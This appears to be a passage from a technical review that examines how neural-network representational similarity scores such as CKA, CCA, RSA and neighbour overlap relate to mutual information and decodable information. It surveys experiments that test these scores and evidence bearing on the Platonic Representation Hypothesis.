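The covariance along the shared direction in pair A is 0.99 × 100 = 99. The two values of linear CKA are

CKA(A) = 99² / (100² + 99 × 1²) = 9,801 / 10,099 = 0.97,

CKA(B) = (100 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.25.

The Gaussian formula gives the opposite order:

I(A) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.99²) = 2.8 bits,

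I(B) = −½ × 100 × log₂(1 − 0.5²) = 20.8 bits.

Pair B shares more than seven times as much information as pair A, yet its CKA is about a quarter as high. The shared direction in pair A accounts for about half of each network's variance (100 out of 199), but it makes up 99% of CKA's denominator because CKA uses squared variances.

CKA can also be low when nothing is missing. Take a network with 100 independent directions of variance 1, and make a copy in which one direction is 100 times larger. Dividing that direction by 100 recovers the original exactly, so the copy has lost no information. All the canonical correlations are 1, and the mutual information is infinite. But the CKA between the network and its copy is

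(100² + 99) / (√100 × √(10,000² + 99)) = 0.10.

If the data are Gaussian, a high CKA guarantees at least a little mutual information. The covariance between two representations equals their matrix of canonical correlations scaled by each network's own variances. No singular value of the canonical correlation matrix exceeds the largest canonical correlation, ρ₁, so linear CKA cannot exceed ρ₁². The mutual information is therefore at least −½ log₂(1 − CKA). This lower bound is 2.5 bits for pair A, close to the true 2.8, but only 0.2 bits for pair B.

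If linear CKA is exactly 1, one representation is a rotated, shifted and uniformly scaled copy of the other, so the two contain the same information. A score just below 1 does not imply this, as pair A shows.

### When the data are not Gaussian

Real activations are rarely Gaussian. The outputs of a ReLU layer, for instance, are never negative and often include many exact zeros. The formula can then greatly underestimate or overestimate the mutual information.

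Suppose network 1 has one neuron whose value x is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and network 2 has one neuron whose value is y = x². Since x determines y, the networks share the whole entropy of y, which is 1.5 bits. But the positive and negative values of x cancel out, so the correlation between x and y is zero, and CCA, linear CKA and the Gaussian formula all give zero. If x could take any value in a continuous range, the shared information would be infinite and all three would still give zero.

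This matters because researchers also use the formula on data that may not be Gaussian. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, warns that the resulting estimate may stay wrong however much data there is, and gives an example where the estimate is zero while the true mutual information grows without limit. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) illustrates a rising line, a falling line, a sine wave and a bell shape, all noisy and each with 1.90 bits of mutual information. A Gaussian pair would need a correlation of 0.96 to share that much, but the correlation for a symmetrical bell shape is zero.

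A correlation can also overstate mutual information. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) gives an example in which the correlation is close to 1 and the mutual information is close to zero. Nearly all the data sit at a single point, and a small fraction forms a tight cloud some distance away. If the cloud contains 1% of the data and its width is a tenth of that distance, the correlation is 0.99. The Gaussian formula would give 2.8 bits for this correlation, but the mutual information is only 0.08 bits because each variable indicates only whether the other is in the cloud.

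Foster and Grassberger thought this unlikely in real applications, except when the data contain outliers. Evaluation sets for neural networks may well contain some. If both networks place a few blank images or garbled captions far from the other inputs, that alone could produce a high linear CKA.

Foster and Grassberger corrected the claim, made in a 2004 paper co-written by Grassberger, that a given correlation always guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information. The minimum depends on how each variable is distributed on its own. If two single variables each have a Gaussian distribution, the Gaussian formula gives a valid minimum even if their joint distribution is not Gaussian. For other continuous variables, Foster and Grassberger recommend replacing the values with their ranks, which doesn't change the mutual information. The correlation is then a Spearman correlation, and a value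 of 0.90 guarantees at least 1.1 bits.

They tried this on measurements of 12,600 human genes under 336 conditions, comparing one cancer gene with each of the others. Most pairs shared more information than the minimum implied by their correlation. Two genes were almost uncorrelated with the cancer gene but strongly dependent on it, apparently because the sample mixed two populations of cells that behaved differently.

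The rank-based minimum also applies to RSA, which often uses a Spearman correlation between distances. Suppose the RSA score is 0.90 over a very large population of inputs. For two inputs drawn independently at random, the distance between them in one network and the distance in the other share at least 1.1 bits. Those distances depend on the networks' responses to both inputs, and two independent inputs carry twice the shared information of one, so the representations must share at least about 0.55 bits per input. That is very little compared with the 10 bits needed to identify one image out of 1,024.

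### What the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion guarantees

HSIC, which is used to calculate CKA, can detect relationships like y = x² if it uses a suitable kernel. Kornblith and colleagues note that with a "universal" kernel, HSIC is zero only when the two sets of variables are independent. A kernel is universal if combinations of its similarity functions can approximate any continuous function. The RBF kernel is universal, but the dot product isn't. Mutual information is also zero only under independence, so HSIC with a universal kernel is zero exactly when mutual information is zero.

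Mutual information and HSIC both compare the real pairing of the two networks' responses with a pairing in which the responses come from independently drawn inputs. Mutual information takes the ratio of each response combination's probabilities under the two pairings and averages the logarithm of that ratio. HSIC is equivalent to the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the most that the average of a function of the two responses can differ between the pairings, given a limit on how large and how jagged the function may be.

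In the y = x² example, the dot product allows only multiples of xy, whose average is zero under both pairings. The RBF kernel also allows functions that are high when x is far from zero in either direction and y is large. Such a function has a higher average under the real pairing, so HSIC is above zero.

As Kornblith and colleagues point out, HSIC is not an estimator of mutual information. With an RBF kernel, HSIC is never more than 1, whereas mutual information has no upper limit. HSIC also depends on distances and on the kernel's bandwidth. If y is a sine function of x, for example, x determines y exactly at any frequency. But as the frequency rises, a kernel with a fixed bandwidth blurs neighbouring peaks and troughs together, and HSIC falls towards zero.

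HSIC is much easier to estimate, because its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. But its guarantee about independence is of little use for comparing networks, because two networks that respond to the same images depend on each other whether or not they are trained. HSIC with a universal kernel is therefore above zero in both cases, and its size depends on the geometry of the two representations.

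Neighbour overlap does not estimate mutual information, although some estimators of mutual information also use nearest neighbours. The best-known comes from the 2004 paper that Foster and Grassberger corrected. For each input, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in both variables together, then counts how many inputs lie within that distance in each variable alone. If many inputs are close in one variable but few are close in both, the variables share little information. A formula turns these counts into an estimate in bits. Neighbour overlap has no unit, cannot exceed 1 and can fall when no information has been lost, as it would for the copy with one enlarged direction.

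### Scores as agreement between decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) obtained a more useful result in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They asked what a linear decoder could extract from each network, and whether the decoders for two networks would give the same output. A linear decoder predicts a property of the input by taking a weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

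The property is a target z, a list with one number per input, such as 1 for each picture of a dog and −1 for every other picture. For network X, the decoder's weights w are the ones that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w.

The first term rewards an output that rises and falls with the target. The second penalizes whatever the matrix G specifies. Harvey and colleagues found the best weights v for network Y in the same way and took the dot product of the two outputs, Xw and Yv. They averaged this over many targets and divided by the corresponding averages for each network compared with itself.

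The penalty determines which similarity score comes out:

- If it applies to the size of the weights, the result is linear CKA.
- If it applies to the size of the decoder's output, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation, at least for networks of equal width.
- If it applies to both, the decoder is a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and its outputs lead to a measure called GULP.

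This explains why pair A has the higher CKA score. A decoder penalised for large weights relies on high-variance directions, because they produce a large output from small weights. Both networks in pair A have the same dominant direction, so their decoders give similar outputs for most targets. The higher score therefore correctly indicates that linear decoders with this penalty would agree more in pair A, although pair B shares more bits.

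The decoder that corresponds to CCA can use a low-variance direction as easily as any other, because nothing penalizes large weights. The lack of a penalty also explains why CCA fails on very wide layers, where both networks' decoders can reproduce any target exactly and so always agree. Karakasis and Saad (2026) warn more generally in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that sufficiently flexible transformations can create agreement between two sets of measurements that have nothing concrete in common.

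Harvey and colleagues average over targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated, so the value for one photograph of a dog doesn't help predict the value for another. In useful tasks, however, similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Harvey and colleagues also derived a version of their result for correlated targets, but it requires the researcher to specify which inputs should have similar values.

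An average can also hide complete disagreement on a particular task. If the target follows one of the 99 private directions of the first network in pair A, that network's decoder recovers it, but the other network contains no information about it, even though CKA is still 0.97. Harvey and colleagues showed how to calculate agreement for the best and worst possible targets, which would expose such cases.

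The Procrustes distance is what remains between two sets of points after rotating or reflecting one set to fit the other as closely as possible. If this distance is small, the decoders' outputs must be close on average, provided the researcher normalizes the representations to match the decoder's penalty. The reverse holds only if the two networks' similarity tables differ along few directions. When they differ slightly along many directions, the outputs can be close on average even though the Procrustes distance is large.

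### What decodable information adds

Decodable information, which some researchers call usable information, is the part of the mutual information that a limited decoder can extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) used it to compare networks in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. For a chosen family V of decoders, the usable information that X provides about Y is

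I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct value of Y. If V contains every possible decoder, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) equals the ordinary mutual information between X and Y.

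With a limited decoder, keeping inputs distinct is no longer enough for two networks to count as sharing everything. Training can also increase the usable information without increasing the total. The amount of usable information can depend on direction, because one network may predict another well without being predictable from it.

Almudévar and Ortega compared two representations using decoders that predict one network's activations from the other's. If the prediction errors are modeled as Gaussian, their normalized measure is the share of variance that the best decoder explains. They calculated this share in both directions and kept the lower value. They also proved that the measure never falls when the family of decoders grows.

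The effect of the choice of decoder is easy to see in the Gaussian examples:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Copy with one direction enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.8 bits | 20.8 bits | infinite |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance explained by the best linear map | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance explained by the best rotation and uniform scaling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

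A linear map predicts the copy perfectly because it can undo the enlargement of one direction, whereas a rotation with uniform scaling can't and explains only 4% of the variance. How much of one network can be predicted from another therefore depends on the decoder the researcher chooses.

Almudévar and Ortega also tested whether the standard scores track usable information in trained networks. Their experiments covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers in total, but they ran this test only on simple, fully connected networks. They compared each score with the variance explained by a rotation and uniform scaling. CKA and RSA followed it closely, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91, while SVCCA was much less reliable, at 0.65.

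These results support using CKA as a rough guide to what a rotation can recover, at least in such networks, but the two measures aren't interchangeable. Pairs A and B both have a value of 0.25 for the best rotation and scaling, but CKA is nearly four times as high for pair A as for pair B. A few dominant directions cause this gap, and the test did not include transformers, which often have a few very large activations. Almudévar and Ortega call the standard scores empirical proxies rather than strict estimators.

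They also examined whether similar representations support the same tasks. Two representations are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input if decoders from some family can convert each into the other without loss, and if applying two decoders from that family in sequence always gives another decoder in the family. But being equally useful for one task does not imply that the representations can be converted this way, because two networks may keep the same information about that task and discard different details of the input. In the experiments, pairs with low representational similarity often performed almost equally well when one network's activations replaced the other's. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks lack shared information about a particular task.

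### Which kinds of agreement imply others

The scores differ in how much agreement they require. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Dai Shi and colleagues rank the possible kinds of agreement in a table, from strongest to weakest. If no two distances within a network are equal, exact agreement of one kind implies exact agreement of every weaker kind.

| What the two networks agree on | Score that depends on it |
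|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | |
| All distances, apart from a common scale | Linear CKA |
| All distances, apart from a common scale and an added constant | RSA with Pearson correlation |
| The order of all distances, from smallest to largest | RSA with Spearman correlation |
| For each input, the ranking of the others from nearest to farthest | |
| For each input, the set of its k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |

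(The distances here are squared distances, which makes no difference to the last three rows.)

The implications run downwards because each row can be worked out from the one above. Knowing all the distances is enough to sort them, and the sorted list is enough to find each input's nearest neighbours. Neither step works in reverse. For example, suppose one network places four inputs at 0, 1, 10 and 12 on a line, and another places them at 0, 2, 10 and 11. Each input ranks the other three in the same order in both networks, so neighbour overlap is perfect for any k. But the closest pair is the first two inputs in one network and the last two in the other, so the sorted lists differ.

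The gap between neighbour overlap and CKA can be very large. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves this by transforming every squared distance D in a network whose activation vectors all have length one into

2 − 2e^(−βD/2),

where β is a positive number. The new value always increases with D, so the order of the distances stays the same. Neighbour overlap and Spearman RSA between the original and the transformed version are both exactly 1. As β grows, however, all the distances approach the same value, and the inputs end up almost equally far from one another. CKA then approaches √(PR/(n − 1)), where PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the original representation effectively uses. With 10 effective directions and 1,001 inputs, CKA falls to 0.10.

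Earlier mathematical results show that the order of the distances between points nearly determines the distances themselves if the inputs are densely packed in a space with few dimensions and both representations must fit in that space. These results do not apply to the example, because its transformed points spread into as many dimensions as there are inputs. Learned representations also tend to have many dimensions, so perfect agreement about neighbours would not establish that two networks have the same overall geometry.

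Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis describes idealized learners that agree on all distances (the top row). Their main evidence is neighbour overlap (the bottom row), which would be compatible with large differences in every row above it.

The table has no row for mutual information. Two networks that agree on all distances are rotated and shifted copies of each other, so they share all their information. The copy with one enlarged direction also shares all its information with the original, but it doesn't meet the condition in any row.

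The ordering also applies only to exact agreement, which real networks never reach. If a researcher accepts high scores instead, a pair of networks can pass a test from a higher row and fail one from a lower row. For example, two networks may have almost identical distances but different tenth-nearest neighbours for an input, because the tenth and eleventh are nearly tied. Unrelated networks can also have a CKA close to 1 if they are very wide and there are few inputs, even though their neighbour overlap is at chance level.

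## Controlled experiments in which the right answer is known

A similarity score is hard to check because nobody can look up how similar two trained networks are. Researchers therefore test scores on networks for which they think they know the answer. They may train several copies of one design from different random starting weights, or "seeds", and expect a high score. They may also damage a representation and expect the score to fall, or change it harmlessly and expect the score to stay the same. Every standard score has done badly on at least one such test, though in some cases the expected answer was doubtful.

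### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

According to Kornblith and colleagues' summary, early results from SVCCA suggested that the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds had little in common. Either the networks really differed, or SVCCA was the wrong way to compare them.

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on a comparison with a clearer expected answer. They trained some image classifiers on correct labels and others on random labels. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing the images, so two memorizing networks are less likely to develop the same features. PWCCA similarity was higher among the networks trained on correct labels, which had learned to generalize, than among those that had memorized. It was also higher among wide networks than among narrow ones, and Kornblith and colleagues later found the same effect of width with CKA.

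Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, used CKA to compare a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers in both comparisons, although the networks' filters looked nothing alike and were not equally useful for classification. This is probably because early layers change the pixels relatively little. Even random filters tend to respond similarly to similar photographs, so two networks can arrange inputs in the same way without having learned anything in common.

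### Finding the same layer in another network

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for similarity measures. They trained two networks of the same design from different seeds, took a layer of one and looked for the most similar layer in the other. With a good measure, the layer in the same position should score highest. They ran the test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. For the transformers, they recorded activations at four points within each layer, and the table gives the lowest and highest results.

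| Score | Correct layer, image networks | Correct layer, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA (mean squared) | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA (bandwidth 0.4 of the median) | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

The image networks had nine candidate layers, so random guesses would be right about 11% of the time. CKA was almost always right, while the CCA family did no better or only slightly better than guessing. On transformers, however, every method did far better than chance, and linear CKA often scored lower than PWCCA.

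Width probably explains much of the difference, because CCA tends to give wide layers high scores regardless of what they represent. If every filter counts as a separate neuron at every position, the first layer of the image network has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 neurons and the last has only 64. The transformer layers all had the same width, and the 75,804 test tokens far outnumbered the neurons, so CCA was more reliable there.

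Kornblith and colleagues also checked one of CKA's results independently. In a network eight times as deep as their standard one, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last layer, according to CKA. They trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added little. They also found that, in the layer just before the output, two networks trained from different random seeds agreed along about ten of the 64 directions, which is roughly the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

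The layer-matching test checks only whether the correct layer gets the highest score. A method passes if it gives 0.9 to the correct layer and 0.8 to the others, and it also passes with 0.2 and 0.1. The test therefore doesn't establish what a particular score means.

### Changes that affect what a network can do

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a similarity score should respond to changes that affect a network's function and ignore changes that don't. They tested CKA, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance, mainly on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

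PWCCA rated the seventh layers of two BERT models from different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA rated these two layers as more similar than the seventh layer and either the fourth or the tenth layer of the same model. PWCCA's rating is compatible with its good results in the table above, because the layer-matching test only compares layers across networks. PWCCA can rank the layers of another network correctly and still rate a change of seed as a bigger difference than a large change in depth.

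CKA did worse when Ding and colleagues removed information from BERT's last layer. They deleted directions, starting with those of lowest variance, and measured how well a linear classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They considered the damage detectable once a measure's score had changed by more than the usual difference between two seeds.

- With PWCCA, the damage became detectable after they had removed about 55% of the directions. The classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%.
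- With the Procrustes distance, this took about 85% of the directions, and accuracy had fallen to 70%.
- With CKA, it took 97% of the directions, and accuracy had fallen to 63%.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before the CKA difference exceeded the difference between seeds. CKA's bias towards high-variance directions therefore also appears in a real language model.

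Ding and colleagues then replaced the intuitive tests with a numerical one. They picked the best-performing representation in a collection and measured how far each of the others was from it in score and accuracy. A good score should rank the representations in roughly the same order as accuracy does. When the collection varied in seed and layer, the rank correlations on the language tasks were 0.88 and 0.91 for CKA, 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes, and 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA. When it varied in seed and number of deleted directions, PWCCA (0.87) and Procrustes (0.86) did better than CKA (0.75).

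They also compared models' accuracy on unusual test data, using 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) from the same starting model with different seeds. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on sentences designed to catch a model that relies on shared words instead of meaning. The similarity scores partly reflected these differences, with rank correlations of 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, although they were computed only on ordinary sentences. PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds had looked like a fault in the first test, which assumed that models trained with different seeds should count as similar, but some of that sensitivity was picking up real differences in behaviour.

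None of the scores did well in the hardest tests. When both the original training and the fine-tuning used different seeds, the highest rank correlation was 0.24 on sentences with antonyms and 0.12 on sentences with numbers. For image networks on blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, it was 0.06.

### Moving CKA while the outputs stay the same

Davari and colleagues instead changed the representation without changing the function. They calculated how linear CKA between a representation and its copy changes when some of the copy's points all move the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the gap between moved and unmoved points accounts for nearly all of the copy's variance. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original already separated those two groups of points, which is usually weakly. By their formula, moving one typical point far away from 9,999 others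 would lower CKA to about 0.001 if the original had 100 effective directions.

Davari and colleagues tested how CKA responds to moving points in a representation, using the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and 10,000 images. They first moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered versions was almost zero, although a single linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, though it had to move much farther. Neither move destroys information as long as the points stay distinct, and the next layer can ignore a move if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

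RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 in a similar test on artificial data, except with the narrowest bandwidth.

Next, they trained a classifier to have whatever CKA values they chose between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network, which was 85.9% accurate. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points when they raised the CKA between all layers, and by 0.5 when they lowered it. They also made the grid of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree and a goblin, with accuracy of at least 85.3%.

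Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But one of them arose without being specified when they trained a network for high CKA between all its layers. A group of images from one class moved far away from the rest, as in their theorem. They also cite earlier work that traced high CKA among the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images. Outliers can therefore raise or lower CKA. This is a particular worry for downloaded models, since outsiders may not know how the developers trained them.

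### A benchmark with several definitions of similarity

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) combines many of these ideas into a benchmark of six tests. It covers 24 similarity measures and 14 network architectures for images, text and graphs (data with links between items, such as citation networks). Two tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy and in individual predictions, and a third checks whether layers become less similar the farther apart they are. The other three use groups of networks trained in deliberately different ways, and a good measure should give higher scores within a group than between groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels are random, how much the training data has been altered for variety, or how reliably an artificial "shortcut" in the input reveals the answer.

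The table gives some of the results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet18, a convolutional network, on photographs. Higher is better and 1 is perfect. The columns for outputs and layer order are rank correlations, so 0 means no relationship. The other two columns measure how well a score distinguishes pairs of networks in the same group from pairs in different groups. Random ordering would give about 0.17 with five groups of five networks and 0.44 with two groups of five.

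| Score (BERT / ResNet18) | Differences in outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard version) | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

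No score did well on every test. Neighbour overlap, for example, perfectly separated image networks trained on different amounts of random labels, but did poorly on the same task for BERT. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard version of neighbour overlap was the best choice for images, even though few researchers had used it there. The benchmark's two versions of the Procrustes method often gave very different results, although they differ only in whether the researcher first rescales the representations.

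Klabunde and colleagues point out that they could not fully control what their networks learned. Two networks might behave identically but work differently inside, so the benchmark could count a correct similarity score as wrong.

### Equal performance with different distances

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analyzed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and the reverse.

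A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input by a table of weights to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second table to get the output. Changing only the second table changes the function but not the hidden representation. Stretching the hidden representation and adjusting the second table to compensate leaves the function the same.

Braun and colleagues found that networks must use task-specific representations to keep working when random noise disturbs their weights. Roughly, large hidden activations magnify errors in the second layer's weights, while small activations require large second-layer weights, which magnify errors in the first layer's weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that similar representations may reflect computational advantages such as this robustness, and not just a shared function.

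*From Plato to Aristotle* shows how the training procedure can determine the answer to the same question. It analyses a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x into a list of features Ex and then approximates x by WEx. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can change the distances between the features.

Gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps EEᵀ − WᵀW at its starting value throughout training. In the simplest case, there is one encoder weight e and one decoder weight w. Perfect reconstruction requires ew = 1, while e² − w² must stay at its initial value c. Together these give

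e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2.

If c is 1.5, then e² is 2, and if c is −1.5, then e² is 0.5. Now suppose that the data vary equally in two directions. Run 1 starts with c = 1.5 for the first direction and −1.5 for the second, and run 2 starts with the reverse. Both runs rebuild the input perfectly, and either run's features determine the other's exactly. But their variances are 2 and 0.5 in one run and 0.5 and 2 in the other, so linear CKA between them is

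(2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 0.5²) = 0.47.

More training data would not help, because the difference comes from the starting weights.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, removes this difference. If ew has to equal 1, e² + w² is smallest when both weights are 1, so every run ends up with the same distances. Forcing the decoder to reuse the encoder's weights has the same effect. Very small starting weights have nearly the same effect because they keep c close to zero.

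The researchers tested this on pairs of autoencoders, giving each run its own training sample of at least 256 examples. Under gradient descent without weight decay, 0 of 48 pairs agreed at each finite sample size, whether the criterion was neighbour sets, distances or CKA. With unlimited data, 0 of 500 pairs agreed. With weight decay, reused weights or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. For gradient descent, the researchers had also predicted that the average disagreement on distances and CKA would match its unlimited-data value by 65,536 examples, but it did not.

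The scores behind the zeros may still have been high, because the paper counts CKA as agreeing only if it is within 0.01 of its maximum. A pair with a CKA of 0.98 would fail. With 4,096 or more examples, the runs reliably kept the same directions of the data under every training procedure. CCA ignores stretching within those directions, so it would be close to 1 for all of these pairs. Here it would be a better guide than CKA to the information that the runs share.

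The results were mixed for image networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. These networks reduced their features to nine coordinates before calculating the output, and the researchers compared the coordinates in 96 pairs of runs for most training procedures. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on both distances and neighbour sets, as expected. Without weight decay, the researchers had predicted that the pairs would not reliably agree on neighbour sets, but all 96 did.

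Small starting weights also worked less well than in the autoencoder. One reason is momentum, a standard training method in which each step carries over part of the previous one. Momentum does not preserve the starting imbalance between the two sets of weights and can create a new one. When the researchers trained the final part of the network by gradient flow instead, the imbalance added only about a fifth as much to the disagreement on distances as under momentum. The starting weights therefore have a measurable effect in real networks, but a far less decisive one than in the autoencoder.

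### Different architectures, objectives and kinds of data

Two networks that differ only in their random seed have the same inputs, layers, activation function and training objective. Any of these could make their representations similar, and two models of different designs may share none of them.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) showed how much the design can matter. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and updates an internal state as it goes. The researchers trained 2,880 of these networks on each of three small tasks, varying the architecture (four types), activation function (two types), size, strength of weight decay and seed.

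In one task, networks had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, of each of three inputs. If the values are equally likely, any two networks that do this perfectly share at least 3 bits of information. The networks also solved the task in much the same way, typically with eight stable internal states, one for each combination of values, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Yet SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings.

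In another task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. On average, trained networks with the ReLU activation function were more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks with the tanh activation function. The similarity score depended more on the activation function than on whether the network had learned the task. A test that compares only different seeds of one design would not reveal this.

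The training objective can have a large effect too. *From Plato to Aristotle* compares two forms of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar vectors. In a simplified model, the two kinds of network eventually agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. Simulations confirmed this, with 94 of 96 pairs agreeing on the order of the distances among eight test inputs after about 17 billion training examples. But in image networks trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbour sets.

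There is some evidence in the other direction. Kornblith and colleagues found a sensible correspondence between the layers of two different convolutional designs when they used CKA, but not when they used the other scores they tried. CKA was also high between the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and much lower between trained and untrained networks. But these networks were all convolutional and processed the same kind of small photograph. The two designs also had no layers in matching positions to serve as the correct answer, so the researchers had to judge whether the pattern made sense.

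Comparing a vision model with a language model is harder still, because the difference in architecture alone might cause a low score. None of these experiments included a vision model and a language model whose true similarity was known. The ReSi benchmark always compares networks of the same architecture on the same kind of data, and even so, the measure that ranked first for language ranked only eighth for images.

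## The 2024 claim that vision and language models converge

Huh and colleagues had no known right answer to check against, so they asked whether different models become more similar as they become more capable. They published a position paper, a format for arguing a point of view, at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis that networks are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality" combines three claims that need separate evidence:

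- Networks represent data more alike as they become larger and more capable.
- This also happens between networks trained on different kinds of data (modalities), such as images and text.
- The representation they are approaching is a model of the world behind the data.

Earlier researchers had called the first claim the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. It could be true without the third claim, because networks might also become alike if researchers share preferences and use the same hardware, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

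Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

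The argument from tasks can't determine the distances between inputs by itself, because a linear decoder can still solve the same tasks, however many there are, after a representation is stretched along one direction. Some preference for simple solutions is also needed, such as the one weight decay provided in the autoencoder experiments.

### Comparing vision models with one another

For the first claim, Huh and colleagues collected 78 vision models, of which 17 were transformers with various training objectives and 61 were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. One ResNet had random weights, and the others had learned by contrastive training on dozens of real and synthetic image collections.

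Huh and colleagues then measured how well a linear classifier could use each model's representation for the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. A model "solved" a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and calculated the average neighbour overlap within each group. For this they used 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365, with ten neighbours per photograph.

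Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. But shared design and similar training data among the strongest models could explain part of the pattern. The strongest models are probably mostly transformers trained on large collections of photographs, and many of the weakest are probably ResNets trained on unusual synthetic images.

The trend also depends on the similarity score. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. With CKNNA, the compromise between CKA and neighbour overlap, the trend between vision and language models became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. Their evidence is therefore mainly about which inputs are close together. Gröger and colleagues later found that the trend in global scores largely disappears after calibration.

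### Comparing pictures with captions

To test the second claim, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They used 1,024 picture-caption pairs, compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, and took the score from the best-matching pair of layers. According to Quanta Magazine, the test included five vision models and 11 language models.

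"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured a language model's capability by how few bits per byte it needed to encode ordinary web text. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly in line with capability, and better vision models were also more similar to the language models. The highest scores belonged to CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's similarity to the language models fell after further training on image classification, which suggests that the score responds to what a model learns about language. Because CLIP learned from captions, its high scores are not evidence that models trained separately on images and text converge.

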